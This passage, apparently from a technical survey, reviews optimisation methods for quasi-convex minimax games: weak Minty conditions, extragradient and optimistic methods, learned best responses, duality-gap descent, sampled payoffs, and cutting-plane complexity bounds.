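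The slow player moves a distance of order ε⁸ per step, so crossing a fixed distance takes at least on the order of 1/ε⁸ steps, compared with 1/ε² for the subgradient method with exact best responses. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise the exponents and expect that they can be improved. The assumption of bounded sets is necessary, because for the payoff xy on the whole plane, descent-ascent spirals outwards with any two constant step sizes.

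### Allowing small violations

Diakonikolas, Daskalakis and Jordan (2020), in *Efficient Methods for Structured Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization*, weaken the Minty condition to

F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ −(ρ/2)‖F(z)‖².

The update may now point away from z*, but only by an amount that vanishes with the square of the gradients. Their method, EG+, is extragradient with a trial step of length 1/L times F and a real step half as long. Making the real step shorter than the trial step creates a margin that can absorb the violation. If ρ < 1/(4L), the margin gives

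‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − (1/(2L))·(1/(4L) − ρ)·‖F(z̄)‖².

Summing this over k steps shows that the smallest ‖F(z̄)‖ so far falls at least as fast as 1/√k, which matches the best rate known under the full Minty condition.

As an example, Diakonikolas and colleagues take the first ratio game above with s = 1/2 and δ = 0.49. The Minty inequality then fails only where u and q both exceed 0.98, and the Minty expression never falls below −0.04. Since ‖F‖² is at least 16 there, ρ = 0.005 is enough, well below the limit of about 0.028. However, this game nearly satisfies the original condition, which holds for s = 1/2 once δ reaches 0.5. It also has constraints, which their theorem does not allow.

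They also say that payoffs that are quasi-convex in x and concave in y have a Minty point. This cannot be true for all games with constraints, because this ratio game has no Minty point, although its payoff is quasi-convex in u and linear in q.

The weak condition does explain the behavior of the numerical ratio game near its saddle point z*. The Minty expression there is of third order in the distance from z*, while ‖F‖² is of second order, so the condition holds for any ρ > 0 on a small enough ball around z*. The convergence proof uses the condition only within twice the starting distance from z*. EG+ therefore converges from every starting point close enough to z*, where the constraints have no effect.

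Later papers have enlarged the range of ρ. Böhm (2023), in *Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions*, reached ρ < 1/L without constraints, using an optimistic gradient method. This kind of method reuses the gradient from the previous step instead of computing one at a trial point, so it needs one gradient evaluation per step instead of two. Böhm's update is

z_{k+1} = z_k − a((1 + γ)F(z_k) − F(z_{k−1})),

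where a must be larger than ρ and at most (1 − γ)/((1 + γ)L). As ρ approaches 1/L, γ has to approach 0, which makes the method very slow. Alacaoglu, Kim and Wright (2024), in *Revisiting Inexact Fixed-Point Iterations for Min-Max Problems*, doubled the limit to 2/L and allowed constraints. Their method needs about 1/ε² gradient evaluations, apart from a logarithmic factor, to reach a point where the first-order conditions for a saddle point hold up to an error of ε.

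All these guarantees concern the size of the gradients. Small gradients imply a small duality gap in a game with gradient domination, but they may not for other quasi-convex payoffs, since F can vanish at a pair far from any saddle point.

### Reweighting the players' gradients

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller*, restore the Minty inequality in some ratio games by multiplying each player's gradient by a positive weight. The idea follows from the identity for ratios above. Suppose that the denominator depends only on the minimiser's strategy, so that the payoff is (x·Ry)/(x·c) for some positive vector c. In the interpretation of a ratio game as a game played in rounds, the minimiser alone then controls when play stops. The identity becomes

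∇_x f(x, y)·(x − x*) = [(x*·c)/(x·c)]·[f(x, y) − f(x*, y)].

The payoff is linear in y, so the maximiser's part of the Minty expression equals f(x, y*) − f(x, y). Multiplying the minimiser's part by (x·c)/(x*·c) and adding it to the maximiser's part gives f(x, y*) − f(x*, y), which is never negative. In the example with s = 1/2 and δ = 0.49, the weighted sum at u = q = 1 is 1.47, compared with −0.04 for the unweighted sum.

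An algorithm can run without the value of x*, because 1/(x*·c) is a constant factor that the proof includes in its measure of distance. The minimiser only has to multiply the gradient by x·c, the probability that the current round is the last.

The generalised Minty property requires weights of this form, a known function of the current pair times an unknown function of z*. Under this property, Anagnostides and colleagues prove that an optimistic gradient method with the weights built into its steps finds an ε-saddle point of such a ratio game within O(1/ε²) steps. As with the subgradient method on φ, the guarantee is for one of the points visited, not necessarily the last. The theorem also covers games with several states and some games with more than two players, as long as a single player controls the transitions between states.

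If the denominator depends on both strategies, as in the numerical ratio game, the minimiser's weight becomes (x·Sy)/(x*·Sy), which does not split into the two required factors. Other weights work in that game. Multiplying the minimiser's gradient by 1/(t − q) and the maximiser's by 1/(t − u), with t ≈ 2.281, makes the Minty expression zero everywhere. But t is the second root of h, whose first root is the equilibrium strategy, so finding these weights amounts to solving the game.

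### Equilibrium problems

The methods so far use ordinary gradients. Yen and Muu use quasi-subgradients instead, in a more general setting. An equilibrium problem consists of a convex set C and a function b of two points, called a bifunction, with b(z, z) = 0 for every z. The task is to find a point z* in C with

b(z*, z′) ≥ 0 for every z′ in C.

A minimax game takes this form with C = X × Y and

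b(z, z′) = f(x′, y) − f(x, y′), where z = (x, y) and z′ = (x′, y′).

Here −b(z, z′) is the players' total gain from deviating to x′ and y′, so z* solves the problem exactly when it is a saddle point.

At each step, their normal-subgradient method finds a quasi-subgradient of b(z_k, ·) at z_k, divides it by its length, takes a step of length v_k against it and projects back onto C. The step lengths must have an infinite sum, but the sum of their squares must be finite. The method needs no best responses, and it converges under three assumptions:

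- b is quasi-convex in its second argument and jointly upper semicontinuous.
- b is pseudomonotone, meaning that b(z, z′) ≥ 0 implies b(z′, z) ≤ 0. It is also paramonotone, meaning that if z* is a solution and b(z*, z) = b(z, z*) = 0, then z is a solution too.
- A solution exists.

The second assumption ensures that b(z_k, z*) < 0 whenever z_k is not a solution, so z* is one of the strictly better points and the direction cannot point away from it. By upper semicontinuity, some ball around z* contains only strictly better points, and the proof continues much as it did for φ. If only finitely many iterates are solutions, the sequence converges to a solution. Otherwise, its distance to the set of solutions tends to 0.

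Yen and Muu tested the method on problems built from ratios of linear functions over the cube [1, 3]ⁿ, with random coefficients and 100 problems for each size. They counted a problem as solved if −min b(z_k, ·) fell below 0.1. For n up to 20, the method solved every problem. At n = 50, it solved 87 problems without checking its iterates. It solved all 100 when it checked each iterate by solving a linear fractional program and stopped once the error was below 0.001. The checks also reduced the average time from 9.8 to 6.7 seconds. These results provide little evidence about the theorem, because Yen and Muu do not report whether the random problems were paramonotone. None of the test problems was a minimax game in the form above.

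For minimax games, b is always pseudomonotone because b(z′, z) = −b(z, z′). The other assumptions are much more restrictive. Like the duality gap, b is a separable sum in z′, so it may not be quasi-convex in z′ even if f is quasi-convex in x and quasi-concave in y.

In a game, paramonotonicity requires that if (x*, y*) is a saddle point, x is a best response to y*, and y is a best response to x*, then (x, y) is also a saddle point. This fails for the payoff xy, because every x is a best response to y* = 0. It fails in the numerical ratio game for the same reason.

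For the payoff xy, both the convergence proof and the method itself fail. The payoff is differentiable and b is linear in z′, so the method reduces to descent-ascent with normalised steps. Each step is perpendicular to z_k and adds v_k² to the squared distance from the origin. Starting at distance 1 with v_k = 1/k, the pair moves outwards towards a distance of √(1 + π²/6) ≈ 1.63 and keeps circling the origin, because the total length of the steps is infinite.

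Yen and Muu (2021) fix this with an extragradient method in *An extragradient algorithm for quasiconvex equilibrium problems without monotonicity*. They minimise b(z_k, z′) + ‖z′ − z_k‖²/(2ρ) over z′ to get a trial point, then search the segment between z_k and that point for a suitable place to compute the direction. Instead of monotonicity, they assume that some z* satisfies b(z, z*) ≤ 0 for every z. This is a Minty condition on payoffs instead of gradients, and every saddle point satisfies it because b(z, z*) = f(x*, y) − f(x, y*).

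However, b still has to be quasi-convex in z′, in a slightly stricter sense. The method must also find a global minimum of the subproblem, which may be nonconvex. In general, it reaches only a quasi-solution, a point z̄ with b(z̄, z′) + ‖z′ − z̄‖²/(2ρ) ≥ 0 for every z′. In the paper's example, b(z, z′) = z′³ − z³ on [−1, 0], the point 0 is a quasi-solution for small ρ, although −1 is the only solution. If b is strongly quasi-convex in z′, the whole sequence converges to the unique solution.

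### Continuous-time dynamics

With infinitely short steps, descent-ascent becomes the pair of differential equations

dx/dt = −∇_x f(x, y) and dy/dt = ∇_y f(x, y).

These are called the saddle-point dynamics. Cherukuri, Gharesifard and Cortés (2015), in *Saddle-point dynamics*, prove that they converge from nearby starting points if f is strongly quasi-convex in x and strongly quasi-concave in y around the saddle points, and its mixed second derivatives are locally Lipschitz.

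Their proof follows the squared distance to a saddle point (x*, y*). If the minimiser faced y* and the maximiser faced x*, strong quasi-convexity and quasi-concavity would pull both players inwards at a rate proportional to ‖x − x*‖² and ‖y − y*‖². In fact, each player faces the other's current strategy. The resulting error is at most

M‖x − x*‖·‖y − y*‖·(‖x − x*‖ + ‖y − y*‖),

where M is the Lipschitz constant of the mixed derivatives. This is of third order, so the inward pull dominates close to the saddle point but may not further away. In the numerical ratio game there is no inward pull at all, because the payoff against either equilibrium strategy is constant, and the dynamics circle.

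Cherukuri and colleagues show convergence from every starting point only when the curvature conditions hold everywhere and the mixed derivatives are constant, so that the error disappears. The payoff must then be a function of x plus a function of y plus a bilinear term. Convergence can also be global in other cases. In their example, (2 − exp(−x²))(1 + exp(−y²)), the mixed derivative varies, but x and y each move towards 0 from any starting point because both factors are positive.

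For minimisation alone, a common substitute for strong convexity is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires that

h(x) − min h ≤ C‖∇h(x)‖²

for some constant C. Gradient descent then converges linearly even if h is not convex. The two-sided version requires this of f(·, y) and of −f(x, ·), with the same C for all x and y. Earlier work had proved that descent-ascent converges under the two-sided condition if one player moves sufficiently faster than the other.

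Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, proved that the difference in speed cannot simply be dropped. He constructs a smooth payoff on the square [−1, 1]² that satisfies the two-sided condition and has a single critical point, a saddle point at the origin. From a whole open set of starting points, the dynamics circle the origin forever. A modified example is even strongly convex in x. Near the origin, a rescaled version of the first payoff is

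(γ/2)x² + xy − (γ/2)y², with γ ≈ 0.253,

and the dynamics there spiral inwards, as they must near any saddle point under the two-sided condition. Further out, Mourrat bends the payoff so that the dynamics conserve a quantity whose level curves are closed loops. The theorem concerns continuous time only. Mourrat expects it to hold for discrete steps too but leaves the proof to future work.

Mourrat's counterexample applies to quasi-convex games. He shows that a nonconstant PL function of one variable on a bounded interval has at most one point with zero slope, and that its second derivative is positive there. Such a function is either monotone or falls and then rises, so his payoff is quasi-convex in x and quasi-concave in y. Both properties hold strongly on the bounded square, with a common modulus. The global result of Cherukuri and colleagues would therefore be false without some condition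 like constant mixed derivatives.

For the same payoff, the subgradient method on φ converges from every starting x, including those from which descent-ascent circles forever, because φ is quasi-convex and Lipschitz. Under the PL condition, gradient ascent in y alone finds a best response at a linear rate.

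## Learned, approximate and sampled best responses

For many payoffs, computing a best response at every step takes too long. If y holds the weights of a neural network, for example, no practical method is guaranteed to find the global maximum over y, and even a local search may take thousands of steps. Restarting the search after every small change in x is also wasteful, because the old response is often still good. Several recent methods therefore keep their responses and improve them a little each time x changes.

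### Responses that train alongside the strategies

Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, do this for games with any number of players. For two players with opposite payoffs, they minimise the duality gap in the form that Goktas and Greenwald use, the maximum over x′ and y′ of

f(x, y′) − f(x′, y).

ApproxED replaces the maximum with the value at a trained pair of responses. It updates the strategies x and y by gradient steps that lower this estimate, and the responses by gradient steps that raise it. The estimate never exceeds the true gap, but it can be far too small if the responses are poor.

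Training a single pair of responses is not enough. For the payoff xy, the strategies and responses then circle, as they do under ordinary descent-ascent. Whenever x changes sign, the best y′ jumps to the opposite side, and a single trained response has to travel the whole distance again. Martin and Sandholm offer two remedies:

- An ensemble of ten candidate responses per player. The strategies move against whichever candidate is currently best. If only that candidate trained, the others might never become useful, which happened in some games. All ten therefore train, with weights from 1 for the best down to 0.1 for the worst.
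- A neural network that takes the current strategies as input and returns a response for each player. Its output can switch as soon as x changes sign.

Martin and Sandholm compare both versions with ten earlier methods, including descent-ascent, extragradient, the optimistic gradient method and one of Goktas and Greenwald's algorithms. They plot averages over 64 runs and give no table of final values, so the results are rankings:

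| Game | Outcome |
| --- | --- |
| Payoff xy | Both versions converge fastest |
| Generative adversarial networks (one network produces fake data, the other tries to detect it) on four synthetic datasets | Both versions produce data closest to the real distribution; one baseline diverges |
| Security game: an attacker picks a point in a square, and a defender picks one or two points and wants to be near it | Both versions do best |
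| Kuhn poker (a very small poker game) with two or three players | Both versions converge fastest |
| Rock paper scissors with three or four actions; two-player matching pennies | Both versions converge fastest |
| Three-player matching pennies; Shapley's game, a two-player game that is not zero-sum | Both versions converge; every baseline diverges |

These are good tests of whether a method cycles, but they provide little evidence about quasi-convex payoffs. In the games with finitely many actions, the method adjusts unrestricted numbers θᵢ and makes the probability of action i proportional to exp(θᵢ). This change of variables can destroy quasi-convexity. Suppose the minimiser loses 1 for choosing the third of three actions and nothing for the others, and the maximiser has no choice. The gap is then the probability of the third action, which is about 0.117 at both θ = (2, −2, 0) and θ =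 (−2, 2, 0), but 1/3 at their midpoint.

### How accurate the responses have to be

For the theory, Martin and Sandholm (2023), in the preprint of *ApproxED*, rely on a theorem that Kiwiel published in 2004 about convex functions. Let z = (x, y), let G be the gap, and suppose that the responses at step k underestimate G(z_k) by at most ε_k. If G is convex, the gradient of the estimate is a subgradient of G up to the error ε_k, and a projected step with multiplier β_k gives

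‖z_{k+1} − z*‖² ≤ ‖z_k − z*‖² − 2β_k(G(z_k) − ε_k) + β_k²C²

for any saddle point z*, where C bounds the gradients. The errors can therefore add at most 2Σβ_kε_k to the squared distance over the whole run. Kiwiel's theorem says that z_k converges to a saddle point if Σβ_k is infinite while Σβ_k² and Σβ_kε_k are both finite. With β_k = 1/k, errors that shrink like 1/√k satisfy this, but a constant error does not.

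ApproxED does not guarantee such accuracy. Its responses follow local gradients, so they can converge to a suboptimal local maximum, leaving an error that never shrinks. The experiments also use a constant learning rate of 0.001, for which Σβ_k² is infinite. Martin and Sandholm say that a general convergence proof is beyond the scope of their work.

Another problem with the response-network version is that its gradient includes the effect of x on the network's output, whereas the convergence argument holds the response fixed. Suppose the payoff is x + 2y, with x and y in [0, 1]. The best response is always y = 1, so φ(x) = x + 2 and the minimiser should choose x = 0. If the network currently returns y = 1 − x, the estimated payoff is 2 − x, and the method moves x towards 1, where φ is largest. Further training may correct the network, but the theorem does not cover the steps taken before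 then.

### Quasi-convex payoffs

Martin and Sandholm address the quasi-convex case in one sentence, citing Hu, Yang and Sim for convergence results on subgradient methods for quasi-convex functions. Those results would apply here only if the gap itself were quasi-convex in x and y together. Suitable payoffs for each player do not ensure this, because the gap is a separable sum.

ApproxED can fail for this reason even with perfect responses, as in the earlier example with payoff x³ + y on [−1, 1]. The estimated gap in that example has the same gradient as the true gap, whatever the responses are, so when the method starts from (1, 0), x again stalls near 0 instead of reaching −1.

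For two players with opposite payoffs, dividing the x-part and the y-part of the gradient each by its own length fixes this. The x-part depends only on the response to x, and the y-part only on the response to y, so the method splits into separate runs on φ and ψ. The lemma on inexact responses then applies to each run if the responses are held fixed when differentiating.

These runs need less accuracy than Kiwiel's theorem requires, as long as one good point is enough. Under the Hölder condition, diminishing steps with a fixed error ε bring φ(x_k) down to v + ε. If the errors ε_k tend to 0 at any rate, they eventually stay below any given ε > 0, so φ(x_k) comes arbitrarily close to v. An early x with a poor response may have a recorded payoff below v, so identifying the good point requires a fresh, more accurate evaluation of the final candidates.

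### Mixed strategies with a fixed number of actions

If a game has no pure saddle point, better responses to a single x and y will not produce one, so multiple oracle methods look for a mixed equilibrium. They keep a finite list of actions for each player, solve the game restricted to these lists, add to each list that player's best response to the solution, and repeat. Kroupa and Votroubek proved that this reaches an approximate equilibrium of a continuous game after finitely many rounds. But the lists keep growing, and every round requires computing an equilibrium of the restricted game and a global best response for each player.

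*Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (Martin and Sandholm, 2024) keeps the number of actions fixed and moves the actions themselves. Each iteration slightly shifts the probabilities to lower the gap of the restricted game. It also moves each action slightly in the direction that improves its payoff against the opponents' current mixtures, with more weight on the better actions. *Incremental Multiple Oracle* (Martin and Sandholm, 2026) presents the successor, with the same design, which moves only the actions that are currently best responses.

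Both papers test seven games, with 16 runs per experiment and 100,000 iterations per epoch, and again show the results as curves. One of the games is (x − y)² on [−1, 1], the earlier example without a pure saddle point. The 2024 method converges once the maximiser has two actions, which can settle at −1 and 1. When each player has only one action, the algorithm reduces to descent-ascent and the gap cannot fall below 1.

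Other games need more actions. Glicksberg and Gross studied the payoff

(1 + x)(1 + y)(1 − xy)/(1 + xy)²

on the unit square. In its only equilibrium, each player chooses a number of at most t with probability (4/π)·arctan √t, and the value is 4/π ≈ 1.273. No finite list reproduces this distribution, so a method with a fixed number of actions always leaves some gap. The gap need not be large, however. Even with one action each it can be as low as about 0.06. In both papers, the measured gap becomes low once the lists are long enough. The 2026 paper measures it by searching a fine grid of actions, so the check does not depend on the trained responses.

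Without a global search, an action can get stuck on one side of a local maximum in the expected cost. In the earlier game with payoffs x³ and −x, the minimiser has to mix −1 and 1/2. Against the maximiser's optimal mixture, the expected cost is (4x³ − 3x)/7, which has a local maximum at x = −1/2. Gradient steps move actions that start to the right of this maximum to 1/2 and those that start to the left to −1. If every action starts on the same side, the minimiser finds only one of the two points it needs. A global best response would find both. Martin and Sandholm leave a convergence proof for their method to future work.

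### Descending the gap in finite games

Minimising the gap directly is well justified for matrix games. If the payoff is x·Ry, φ is a maximum of linear functions and ψ is a minimum of linear functions, so the gap is jointly convex in x and y. In *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games*, Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2025) use this convexity to develop a method that requires solving only small linear programs.

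Suppose the entries of R lie between 0 and 1. At each step, the method lists every column within ρ of the best response to x and every row within ρ of the best response to y. A linear program then finds the target pair (x′, y′) that minimises

max over listed columns j of x′·Rⱼ − min over listed rows i of (Ry′)ᵢ,

and the players move a fraction ρ/2 of the way towards it. The move is short enough that no unlisted row or column can overtake all the listed ones. The new gap is therefore at most (1 − ρ/2) times the old gap, plus ρ/2 times the minimum of the linear program. This minimum is never positive, because an equilibrium is one possible target, and for it the first term is at most v and the second at least v. Every step thus shrinks the gap by a factor of at least 1 − ρ/2, and reaching a gap of δ takes of the order of (1/ρ)·log(1/δ) steps.

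Fasoulakis and colleagues prove this bound for a variant that halves its target accuracy from round to round. Their bound for the basic method is larger by a factor of 1/δ, but the argument above shows that this factor is unnecessary. A larger ρ reduces the number of steps but makes the linear programs bigger, and at ρ = 1 a single program solves the game.

Fasoulakis and colleagues first compared their variants on random games with 500 to 5,000 strategies per player and a target gap of 0.01. The fastest variant lists each player's 100 best responses, and they then compared it with other solvers. It was much faster than solving the full linear program. It also beat the optimistic gradient method when both started from a pure strategy pair. From uniform strategies, it was slower on the smaller games and faster on very large ones. It occasionally got stuck when the target accuracy was much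 higher. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it requires a list of all responses within ρ, and there may be more than 100 of them.

The method does not apply directly to ratio games, because their gap need not be quasi-convex. But it could solve the matrix games R − tS that arise in the level-set method, once their entries are shifted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

With three or more players, convexity is lost even in finite games. In *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2026) minimises the sum of all players' gains from deviating. He represents each strategy by the probabilities of whole sequences of moves, so a linear program finds an exact best response. The sum of gains is convex in any one player's strategy when the others are fixed, but not in all strategies together, and the method has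 no worst-case guarantee.

Ganzfried tested the method on three-player Kuhn poker with five cards. An exact solver that takes 1.1 seconds on the four-card game could not solve this one in eight hours. After 20,000 iterations, the largest gain available to any player was 0.0016. Minimising this largest gain directly, instead of the sum of the players' gains, left it at 0.0236. The curve fell almost steadily, but this may be partly because the steps kept getting shorter, as the step multipliers shrink geometrically and add up to only about 200.

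With six cards, two older methods, fictitious play and counterfactual regret minimisation, did better than Ganzfried's method throughout. The best results came from running 1,000 iterations of fictitious play, in which each player responds to the others' average past play, and then switching to Ganzfried's method, which reduced the largest gain to well below 0.0001.

### Sampled payoffs

The methods so far use exact payoff values. In many games, however, the payoff is an expected value that we can only estimate from samples. The estimation error affects the choice of a response differently from the direction of a step.

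The maximiser can also choose a response from samples. If it has n options and the sampled payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality, 2·ln(2n/δ)/ε² samples per option are enough to find a response within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The lemma on inexact responses then applies.

The direction is harder to estimate from samples, because the average of normalised gradients is not the normalised average gradient. *Beyond Convexity* (Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) illustrates this with samples of a convex function of one variable. In one case, the sampled slope to the right of x = −3 is −0.05 with probability 0.9 and 0.95 with probability 0.1. The average slope is 0.05, so the expected function decreases towards its minimum at x = −3. Ordinary stochastic gradient steps move towards this minimum on average, but a normalised step based on one sample moves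 away from it 90 per cent of the time, and one based on the average of two samples does so 81 per cent of the time. If the normalised method starts from 0 with steps of length 0.1 and batches of two, its chance of ever coming within 0.1 of the expected function's minimum value is less than 1 in 260,000.

Larger batches solve the problem. The theorem by Hazan and colleagues uses 1/ε² steps, each with a batch of log(1/ε)/ε² samples, up to constants. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the Lipschitz constant and starting distance are both 1, and the accuracy parameter ε and failure parameter are both 0.01, the method takes 10,000 steps with about 76,000 samples each, or about 760 million samples in total. The theorem then guarantees a point within 3ε of the minimum with probability at least 0.98. For convex functions, stochastic gradient descent needs only about 1/ε² samples in total.

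The theorem also assumes that, for every batch, either the batch average at the current x is within ε of its value at x*, or its gradient there is nonzero and has the small ball around x* from the basic inequality on the correct side. This condition can hold for functions that are not quasi-convex, such as 1/(1 + exp(−x₁)) + 1/(1 + exp(−x₂)) on a square. But it does not follow from quasi-convexity of the individual samples, since the number of local minima of their sum can grow exponentially with the dimension. Hazan and colleagues consider the assumption plausible when the samples have nearly the same minimiser.

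Their theorem needs batches of about 1/ε² samples, while their general counterexample shows that 0.2/ε samples are not enough in general. They left open which figure is closer to the batch size actually needed, and the later results below do not settle it. *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing* (2023) applies the theorem to a quasi-convex routing problem, again with batches of order 1/ε². *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) still describes normalised methods as typically requiring large batches or low-variance gradients. *Stochastic Non-Smooth Convex Optimization with Unbounded Gradients* (2026) avoids normalisation in its stochastic algorithms because of the bias.

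A method can use a single sample per step if it uses momentum, which averages gradients over time before normalising them. Upadhyay, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) prove in *Beyond Bounded Variance* that such a method reduces the gradient of a smooth nonconvex function to size ε in about 1/ε⁶ steps, even if the noise grows with the distance from the starting point. A variance-reduced version needs about 1/ε⁴ steps under a stronger smoothness assumption. For a quasi-convex payoff, however, a small gradient may only mean that x is near a flat point that is not a minimum, as x³ has at 0, and φ is usually not smooth because it has kinks where the best response changes.

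Ratio games offer a different way out, because Yen and Muu's vector g = Ry − αSy has a meaningful length. If y is a best response to x and α = φ(x), then

g·(x − x*) = (x*·Sy)·(φ(x) − f(x*, y)) ≥ s_min·(φ(x) − v),

where s_min is the smallest entry of S. There is no need to normalise g, and one independent sample of R and S gives an unbiased estimate of it. The usual proof for stochastic subgradients then gives an expected error of order 1/√K for the best of K points, without large batches for the direction. An error e in α adds at most |e|·(s_max/s_min − 1), where s_max is the largest entry of S. Finding y and α may still take many samples.

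Function values alone can also be enough. Khachatryan and Lara analyse a stochastic finite-difference method, which estimates slopes from differences between function values, for quasi-convex objectives with strongly quasi-convex constraints. Its error after k steps is of order k^(−1/4), so an accuracy of ε takes about 1/ε⁴ steps. They also report an earlier result by Khachatryan that is closer to the reduction to φ. For a maximum of quasi-convex functions with Lipschitz gradients on a compact convex set, a method of this kind has an error of order 1/√k.

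## Which versions of the problem are tractable and which are hard

A subgradient method uses each quasi-subgradient for one step and then discards it. If g is a quasi-subgradient of φ at c, every z with g·(z − c) > 0 has φ(z) ≥ φ(c), so cutting-plane methods exclude that half-space from the rest of the search. Their step count grows with log(1/η), where η is the accuracy, instead of a power of 1/η, but it also grows with the dimension.

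### Cutting planes

The centre-of-gravity method starts with K₁ = X, a compact convex set of dimension d, and repeats two steps:

1. Compute the centre of gravity c_k of K_k, a best response to c_k, and a nonzero quasi-subgradient g_k parallel to the plane that contains X.
2. Let K_{k+1} be the part of K_k where g_k·(z − c_k) ≤ 0.

The method again keeps the point with the lowest φ. A hyperplane through the centre of gravity of a convex body leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, by a theorem of Grünbaum that *Descending Everest, Part I* (2026) uses for convex functions. So after K cuts, at most (1 − 1/e)^K of the volume of X remains.

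To turn volume into accuracy, shrink X towards a minimiser x* by a factor s < 1. The small copy has s^d times the volume of X. Once s^d exceeds (1 − 1/e)^K, some cut must have removed a point z of the copy, and so φ(c_k) ≤ φ(z) for the centre c_k of that cut. If X has diameter D, then z is within sD of x*, and the Hölder condition gives

φ(c_k) ≤ φ(z) ≤ v + L(sD)^p.

Setting L(sD)^p = η and solving for K shows that the method reaches accuracy η within

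2.18·(d/p)·ln(LD^p/η)

steps, rounded up, where 2.18 is −1/ln(1 − 1/e). The proof uses the Hölder condition only at points of X, so L can be the constant measured on X, which was not safe for the subgradient method.

The table compares this with the subgradient count for p = 1 and R = L = D = 1.

| Accuracy η | Subgradient steps | Centre-of-gravity steps | Dimension at which the two are equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
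| 0.1 | 100 | 5d | 20 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 10d | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 15d | 66,000 |

For p = 1/2 the difference is much larger, because p is a factor in the new step count but an exponent in the old one. Reaching an accuracy of 0.01 then takes 20d steps instead of 10⁸.

Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026), in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, recommend methods whose step count does not depend on the dimension for problems with a million variables or more, and cutting planes for problems with about a hundred variables that need high accuracy. Even for convex functions, neither step count can be improved by more than a constant factor within its own range. The examples that force 1/η² steps need a high dimension, because the centre-of-gravity method would solve them faster in a low one. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) makes the same point about smooth convex functions.

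In one dimension the centre of gravity is the midpoint, so the method is bisection. In the numerical ratio game, bisection tries u = 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.1875 and 0.21875. At the fifth point φ is about 0.4386, which is within 0.0002 of v. The subgradient run in the earlier table needed thirteen points to get that close.

In higher dimensions, finding the centre is the hard part. *A Cutting-plane Method for Semidefinite Programming* (2021) notes that computing it exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, even for polytopes whose corners have only 0s and 1s as coordinates. There are three practical substitutes:

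- A random walk can estimate the centre. In the version that *Minimizing Convex Functions with Rational Minimizers* (2020) uses, T cuts leave at most (2/3)^T of the volume with high probability.
- The ellipsoid method encloses the remaining set in an ellipsoid, whose centre is known. But each cut shrinks the volume only by a factor of e^(1/(2d)), so the count is of order d² instead of d. In ten dimensions, accuracy 0.01 takes more than 900 steps by this bound, compared with about 100.
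- Vaidya's method uses a different centre that takes polynomial time to compute, and its count is again proportional to d, up to logarithmic factors.

As in the subgradient method, best responses that are accurate only to ε add at most ε to the final error.

### Quasi-convex in x and quasi-concave in y

If f is also quasi-concave in y, a cutting-plane method can find the best responses too. For p = 1, the total number of inner steps is then of order d·m·log²(1/η), where m is the dimension of Y. For example, suppose that each player has ten dimensions, that p = L = D = 1, and that the outer and inner searches both have a target accuracy of 0.01. A run on φ takes about 100 outer steps with about 100 inner steps each, and a second run on ψ takes the same number. Together, these roughly 20,000 inner steps give a pair with a duality gap of at most 0.04. Nested subgradient runs would need about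 200 million inner steps.

In this sense the quasi-convex–quasi-concave game is tractable. The claim assumes the following:

- X and Y are convex and compact, and f is continuous, so a saddle point exists.
- f satisfies a Hölder condition in each variable. The constant L can be large, since only its logarithm matters, but p must not be close to 0.
- At every point it visits, the algorithm can compute a nonzero quasi-subgradient of f(·, y) or −f(x, ·).
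- For the ellipsoid method, the algorithm can also separate any point outside X or Y from the set by a hyperplane.
- The dimensions are moderate. A mixed strategy over all routes through a network, for example, may have exponentially many entries.

When the payoff is a ratio of a kind covered by Yen and Muu's rule, the rule gives the vectors directly. When the payoff is pseudo-convex in x and pseudo-concave in y, its gradients can be used as the vectors, if the computer can calculate even very short gradients accurately enough to find their direction. Quasi-convexity usually has to be established from the form of the payoff. Chirkov, Gribanov and colleagues (2018), in *On the complexity of quasiconvex integer minimization problem*, cite a proof that deciding whether a polynomial is quasi-convex is NP-complete.

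### Values and gradients alone

The problem remains hard under quasi-convexity if the algorithm has access only to values and gradients. Chirkov and colleagues use a quasi-convex function that is 0 at one hidden grid point and 1 everywhere else. Comparing its values at two points reveals nothing unless one of them is the hidden point. With N grid points, any comparison-based method needs at least N − 1 comparisons in the worst case.

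This function is discontinuous, but a similar argument works for a Lipschitz function and a method that also sees gradients. Let x range over the cube [0, 1]^d, and let

φ(x) = min{‖x − z‖, 0.1}

for a hidden point z. This function is quasi-convex and satisfies the Hölder condition with p = L = 1. More than 0.1 away from z, its value is always 0.1 and its gradient is 0. Now divide the cube into 5^d smaller cubes with sides of 0.2 and suppose that z is the centre of one of them. A query in the wrong small cube rules out only that cube, so a deterministic method may need 5^d − 1 queries before it can name a point with φ below 0.1. For d = 20 that is almost 10¹⁴. With a nonzero quasi-subgradient at each point, the centre-of-gravity method gets within 0.05 of the minimum in about 200 steps.

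The payoff f(x, y) = min{‖x − z‖, 0.1} does not depend on y, so it is also quasi-concave in y, and (z, y) is a saddle point for every y. The exponential bound therefore holds for quasi-convex–quasi-concave games too. It applies to finding saddle points but not stationary points, since every point on the plateau where f = 0.1 is stationary.

When a function has no plateaus, comparisons of function values can be enough to minimise it. *On quasi-convex smooth optimization problems by a comparison oracle* (2024) uses comparisons to estimate the direction of the gradient, then takes normalised steps. If the function is smooth and strictly quasi-convex and its gradients are not too small, 18D²/ε² of these steps are enough to reach accuracy ε.

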